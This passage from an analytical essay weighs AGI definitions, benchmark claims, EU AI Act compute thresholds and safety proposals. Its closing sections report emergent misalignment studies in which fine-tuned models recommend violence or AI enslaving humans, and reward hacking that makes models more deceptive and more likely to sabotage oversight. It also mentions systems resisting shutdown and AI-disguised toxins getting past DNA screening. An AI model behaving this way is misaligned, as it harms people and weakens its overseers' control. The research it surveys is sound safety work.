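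ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra:

- 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.
- 99.9 percent, at a cost of about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the difference and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement in one generation of models.

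The higher score is legitimate, since it seems reasonable to let a model keep its train of thought between moves, as a person playing one of these games would. The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer's system can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9 percent score reflects the harness as well as the model.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. By Chollet's definition, this is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can pick up some new skills as efficiently as people do. But the formula covers only part of his definition, because it counts actions in the new game and not the vast amount of practice and text Astra learned from beforehand. The games are also small, and each has a definite goal. Goertzel's complaint that DQN had learned new games but not new domains applies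 here too, though much less strongly.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Before Astra existed, several people had already announced that AGI had arrived. *Well, That Happened Fast*, a blog post from early 2026, gives two examples. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia wrote that agents able to work for long periods were "functionally AGI". Soon afterwards, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the academic case in a comment in *Nature*. The post quotes their conclusion that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved".

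Chen and his co-authors assumed that people have general intelligence, which they defined informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Their argument is strongest against critics who demand perfection, because every person is bad at many things and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. But a person who can't yet do a job can usually learn it over several months and remember it afterwards. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition treats this ability as a basic part of human thought.

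The investor Marc Andreessen dated the arrival of AGI to the first half of 2026. He explained, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, that 99 percent of the time AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he could ask. This is evidence about answering questions, which is only one part of most experts' work.

OpenAI's Astra model led to many more claims that AGI had arrived. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model reached the limit of what the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark can measure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which is connected with the field's conference and journal, notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or named a test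 for it.

The word "AGI" once mattered to OpenAI's business because the company's agreement with Microsoft included terms that depended on it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) writes that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". With no money depending on the term, OpenAI was free to use it more loosely. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term.

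ARC Prize did not endorse the claim. It said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Its refusal is more persuasive because it had good reason to be impressed, and one of its staff praises the model in OpenAI's own announcement.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that success on ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI, despite the test's name. He thought Astra was a real advance and was pleased that it wrote down the rules of each game in symbols, an approach he had recommended for years. But he said nobody knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

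R1's results gave some support to this expectation, since training on checkable problems did little to improve its answers to open-ended requests. Marcus's objection is also testable. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

No one has publicly tested a model against the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The news site EconoTimes noted in late October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional work. Even a high score would not have shown that Astra could do most paid work without supervision, but it would have been more relevant to the charter's definition than a score on games.

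The claim also depends on which system is being judged. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Brockman's claim was about Astra, although Drexler would readily have called the whole collection of systems intelligent.

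### The four tests of 2013

Muehlhauser's four tests give a more concrete picture of what present systems can do.

Language models have passed easier versions of the Turing test than Muehlhauser's. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, after five-minute text conversations with the model and a real person. Muehlhauser's version lasts 30 minutes and includes sound and pictures, so those results don't show whether a model would pass it. AGI Society's only evidence on the Turing test comes from earlier GPT models. A pass would also be less impressive now than people expected in 2013, because Morris and colleagues are surely right that the test often measures how easy people are to fool.

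Astra can explain how to make coffee, but it would need a robot to take the coffee test, which involves making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. OpenAI reported no results for Astra on this kind of physical work. Failing the test would not count against Astra under DeepMind's levels or Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since both leave out physical skills.

The robot college student test, in which a machine must earn a degree, combines tasks that language models do very well with tasks they do badly. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so examinations would probably be the easy part. A student also has to build on last year's courses, work with other people and attend laboratory classes. A fairer version for a system without a body would be an online degree, completed with no human help and with one continuous record of what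 the system has learned.

**The employment test.** Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 59.3 percent on another test, Agents' Last Exam. These scores are impressive, but Nilsson asked for complete automation, and an employer would still have to find and repair the other 30 or 40 percent of the work. Nobody has agreed on the standard list of jobs that Muehlhauser suggested, so it is hard to say how far away a pass might be.

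Muehlhauser expected robots to make coffee before they earned degrees. The mental parts of earning a degree now look easier for AI than making coffee. He had made the natural assumption that tests that take people longer to prepare for are also harder for machines.

### Forecasts for different definitions

Forecasts made in 2026 vary by decades, partly because they predict different things. In July, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well at school mathematics and common-sense language puzzles, and explore Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game that DQN failed at.

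They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Its requirements include passing a longer Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine, and physically assembling a complicated model car. This stricter definition made the expected date about four years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), defining AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the date would be later, because the experts allowed for the possibility that it won't arrive this century.

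Definitions explain only part of the difference between 2028 and 2050, because the Institute and Metaculus also asked different people. Aguilera Briones cites survey results from experts who were asked different questions. The experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Since jobs are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task could do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

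## The distinction in law and safety proposals, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters can each choose their own definition of AGI, but a law needs a definition that companies can use to determine whether it applies to them. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI", a category that includes systems much less capable than AGI, and does not use the term AGI.

### From intended purposes to general-purpose models

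The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, had heavy obligations, while developers of spam filters had almost none. This approach suits narrow AI, which has one purpose, but it suits a model like GPT-3 badly because the developer can't know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to rank job applicants.

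EU governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021, a compromise text added an article on general-purpose AI, mainly to clarify that developers of such systems had no duties under the Act unless somebody gave the system a regulated purpose. A year later, the week after ChatGPT's release, the governments adopted a position that would apply some of the high-risk rules to these systems. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation, and in December the negotiators agreed to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the original purpose-based scheme. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the result a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but questions whether regulators can enforce it and whether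 it will last.

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also requires that other companies can build the model into a variety of products. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* notes.

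This definition is mainly about breadth and requires only modest performance. It doesn't mention autonomy or compare the model with people, so a chatbot can fail every research definition of AGI and still be general-purpose in law. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

### The compute thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that the definition gives companies no specific criteria to check. The Commission also thought it infeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to do, so it chose a proxy that companies can calculate, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text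 into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects that the law should not cover.

A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For GPT-3, this gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³. GPT-3 would almost certainly count as general-purpose if a company put it on the European market today.

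One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It used about three times as much compute as GPT-3 and it produces text, so it passes both parts of the test. But if transcription is all it can do well, it is not a general-purpose model. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it is unusually general.

Compute therefore creates a presumption that a model is general, and breadth decides the hard cases. Since nobody has specified how much breadth is "significant", a company with a borderline model still has to judge whether it is general, which the threshold was meant to avoid. I suspect few companies will face this problem for now, because most commercial language models are far above the threshold and most specialised models are obviously specialised.

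The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, incident reports and protection against theft. It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a rough guide, because DeepSeek's R1 was among the best reasoning models of early 2025 but pretraining its base model took only about a third of the threshold amount. The base model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so pretraining took roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but cannot avoid the duties by citing its safeguards.

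As a guide, the Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Aguirre's triple intersection

The EU allows companies to build general-purpose models as long as they meet these duties. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies well before they build the most capable ones. In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and says the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

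A system that lacks high intelligence, generality or autonomy is easier to control. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but is neither general nor autonomous. A driverless car acts on its own, but only on roads. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent while people decide what to do with the answers. A system with all three properties could make long plans and deal with surprises, including attempts to switch it off, and it could replace people instead of helping them.

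Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and cap how fast a system runs. Developers would face stricter safety requirements and legal liability as their systems came closer to the triple intersection. People could keep narrow AI and a good deal of general-purpose AI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, describes "Tool AI" as combining narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about human level, and guaranteed control.

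The scheme improves on a division between narrow and general AI because it explains why a broad chatbot might be acceptable. But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add, as developers showed when they connected chatbots to software that acts on the chatbots' answers. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how customers use a model as well as how its developer trained it. A cap on compute also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If training became twice as efficient every year, after five years the same cap would allow a model that once needed 32 times as much compute.

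Another problem is that some countries may refuse to take part. Aguirre responds that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track the chips and build limits into them. This might work for very large data centres, at least while so few companies can supply the chips, but rival governments would still have to agree on inspections.

### The statement on superintelligence

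On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the early supporters, so the coalition was politically broad. By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures.

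Its supporters argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that people can get most of the benefits of AI without one. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the alternative as controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. He denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

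The statement is too vague to serve as a law. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's definition requires only "most". A system that outperformed everyone on 60 of 100 cognitive tasks would meet Hardin's definition but fall far short of the statement's. A regulator would also have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had trained it.

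The condition about consensus raises a harder problem, because researchers may need to study systems close to superintelligence to find out whether they can control one, and a strict prohibition could prevent that research. Supporters can reply that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, and that developers shouldn't be allowed to build a product they can't show is safe. Most countries treat new drugs this way, although drug companies can start by testing a small dose, and AI developers may have no equivalent.

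The evidence of public support is decent but easy to exaggerate. In the Institute's American poll, 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but someone who wants more regulation or has no opinion doesn't necessarily agree with that.

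*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a coalition text from March 2026, is more specific in opposing designs that allow a system to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. An inspector could test for some of these without deciding how intelligent the system is, and a fairly narrow program could violate such a rule.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, but his own research plan aims for AI that is broad and intelligent but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data, and the second uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer.

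Karnofsky's tool AI also reported instead of acting, but Bengio and colleagues say much more about how to keep a system from developing goals. They would train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens when people use its answers. They would also have it answer some questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. An ordinary election forecast, for example, might change how people vote, and a system that learned from the results could learn to make its forecasts come true. If it forecasts the result in a world without it, it has nothing to gain by influencing voters.

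"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" suggests using Scientist AI to speed up research, to check other AI agents' actions, and eventually to help people build smarter systems safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail could be valuable even if companies ignore the rest of the plan and keep building agents.

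Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If an agent takes 10,000 actions at that limit and the risks are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guardrail would therefore have to evaluate whole plans, and its probabilities would have to be accurate for rare events, which provide the least data for checking them.

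The older objections to tool AI also apply, since a user who automatically acted on each answer would turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues want safeguards against dangerous questions, but a company that wanted an agent could leave those safeguards out. Nobody has yet shown that a non-agentic system of this kind can match the leading models.

The plan is also in tension with the statement. If a Scientist AI understood the world better than any person, it could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which would make it a superintelligence by Hardin's definition. Bengio could consistently want both, since he expects to show that such a system is safe before anyone builds it at full strength. But a prohibition based on intelligence alone would cover systems like this one that Aguirre's scheme might allow.

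### Specialised tools in biology

All of these proposals allow specialised tools, and many of their supporters treat such tools as the safe option. Biology is the best field in which to test that view, because a model that designs proteins or molecules may be useless for anything else and still help someone make a weapon.

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, gave an early warning that narrow AI could help design chemical weapons. They had a program that proposed new drug molecules and penalised toxic ones. For a conference on weapons control, they reversed the penalty. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted were more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than listing one. Still, the program needed only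 a small change to propose poisons instead of medicines, and it had no general intelligence or autonomy.

A March 2025 review by the US National Academies found that existing biological tools could design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus, partly for lack of data. That September, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used the Evo genome models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The result made part of the Academies' judgment look dated within six months, but it doesn't show that anyone can design a human pathogen. The designs followed a well-studied natural virus with only 11 genes, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data.

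RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological tools in the same month. They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, 8 of which were fully open for anyone to download. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 repeated these results and added that only 3 percent of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

One defence outside the models is screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, however, Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design tools could disguise known toxins well enough to get past some screening software. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work as toxins.

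Narrow tools still seem safer than general agents in one important respect, because a tool like Evo will not decide to release a virus or resist being switched off. The danger comes from people, who need a laboratory and considerable skill to misuse it. A general model may reduce the skill required by explaining how to use the tool and what to do when an experiment fails, so the two kinds of system are probably more dangerous together than either is alone. Calling narrow AI safe can therefore only mean that it is safe from loss of control, since people can clearly misuse it.

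The EU's criterion for general-purpose models covers this hazard poorly. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and training it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. But the Commission's criterion excludes Evo 2 because it generates DNA instead of language. President Biden's 2023 executive order, by contrast, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ FLOP) than for most other models (10²⁶ FLOP). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

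### Emergent misalignment

Drexler's revised account of AI services relies on training general models further for narrow jobs. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model for one job can also change how it behaves outside that job, though it seems natural to expect otherwise.

"Emergent Misalignment" (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each request was paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave people.

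Betley and his colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a good reason for it, such as a class on computer security. Neither became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

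Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment.

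Realistic training had milder results. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, but the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for a related effect without training. It puts eight examples of risky advice in the prompt and finds that how the prompt frames them makes a large difference.

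### How robust the effect is

The headline rates are hard to compare. Most experiments use another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Changing the scoring model, the cut-offs or the handful of questions can change the rate a good deal.

Some of the counted answers may not be emergent. One of the usual questions is how to make a quick buck, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally answer it badly. It also reports that, in two well-known families of open models, training on insecure code produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

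Harmless training data can also produce similar rates of misaligned answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on unusual tastes in art and on toilet humour. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 and 4.5 percent respectively counted as misaligned, against about 4 percent in an earlier experiment with deliberately flawed code. This weakens the idea that a model always infers malice from malicious examples. But it also means that a company could not prevent misalignment just by filtering out harmful examples.

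Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and flattery. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and checked whether the models had simply become less capable. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. The phenomenon therefore still appeared under better measurement, but models with the same overall rate of misalignment could be misaligned in very different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

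Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the whole model turns into an evil character. In their experiments on six open models, a question was more likely to get an evil answer if the original model represented it similarly to the training data. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by an average of 52.5 percent. The two groups studied different models, so both could be partly right, but Li and colleagues' account is more useful to developers because it lets them predict which questions are risky.

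Repairing a misaligned model also looks less simple than it first did. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) initially got a similar result on one open model with about 40 examples of good financial advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

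This doesn't mean that every customised model is dangerous. Companies don't usually train on thousands of deliberately bad answers, and training on good answers to the same requests caused almost no trouble. The experiments show that a general model stays general after it is fine-tuned for a narrow job. It keeps its other abilities, and its behaviour outside the job can change without anyone testing for it. Limiting what the product can access and do confines it more dependably than further training.

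The EU's rule for modified models would not cover the problem. A company that adapted DeepSeek's base model would become the provider of a new model only if it trained the model on roughly a third as much data as DeepSeek did, or about 5 trillion tokens. Training it on 6,000 coding examples of 500 tokens each would use only 3 million tokens.
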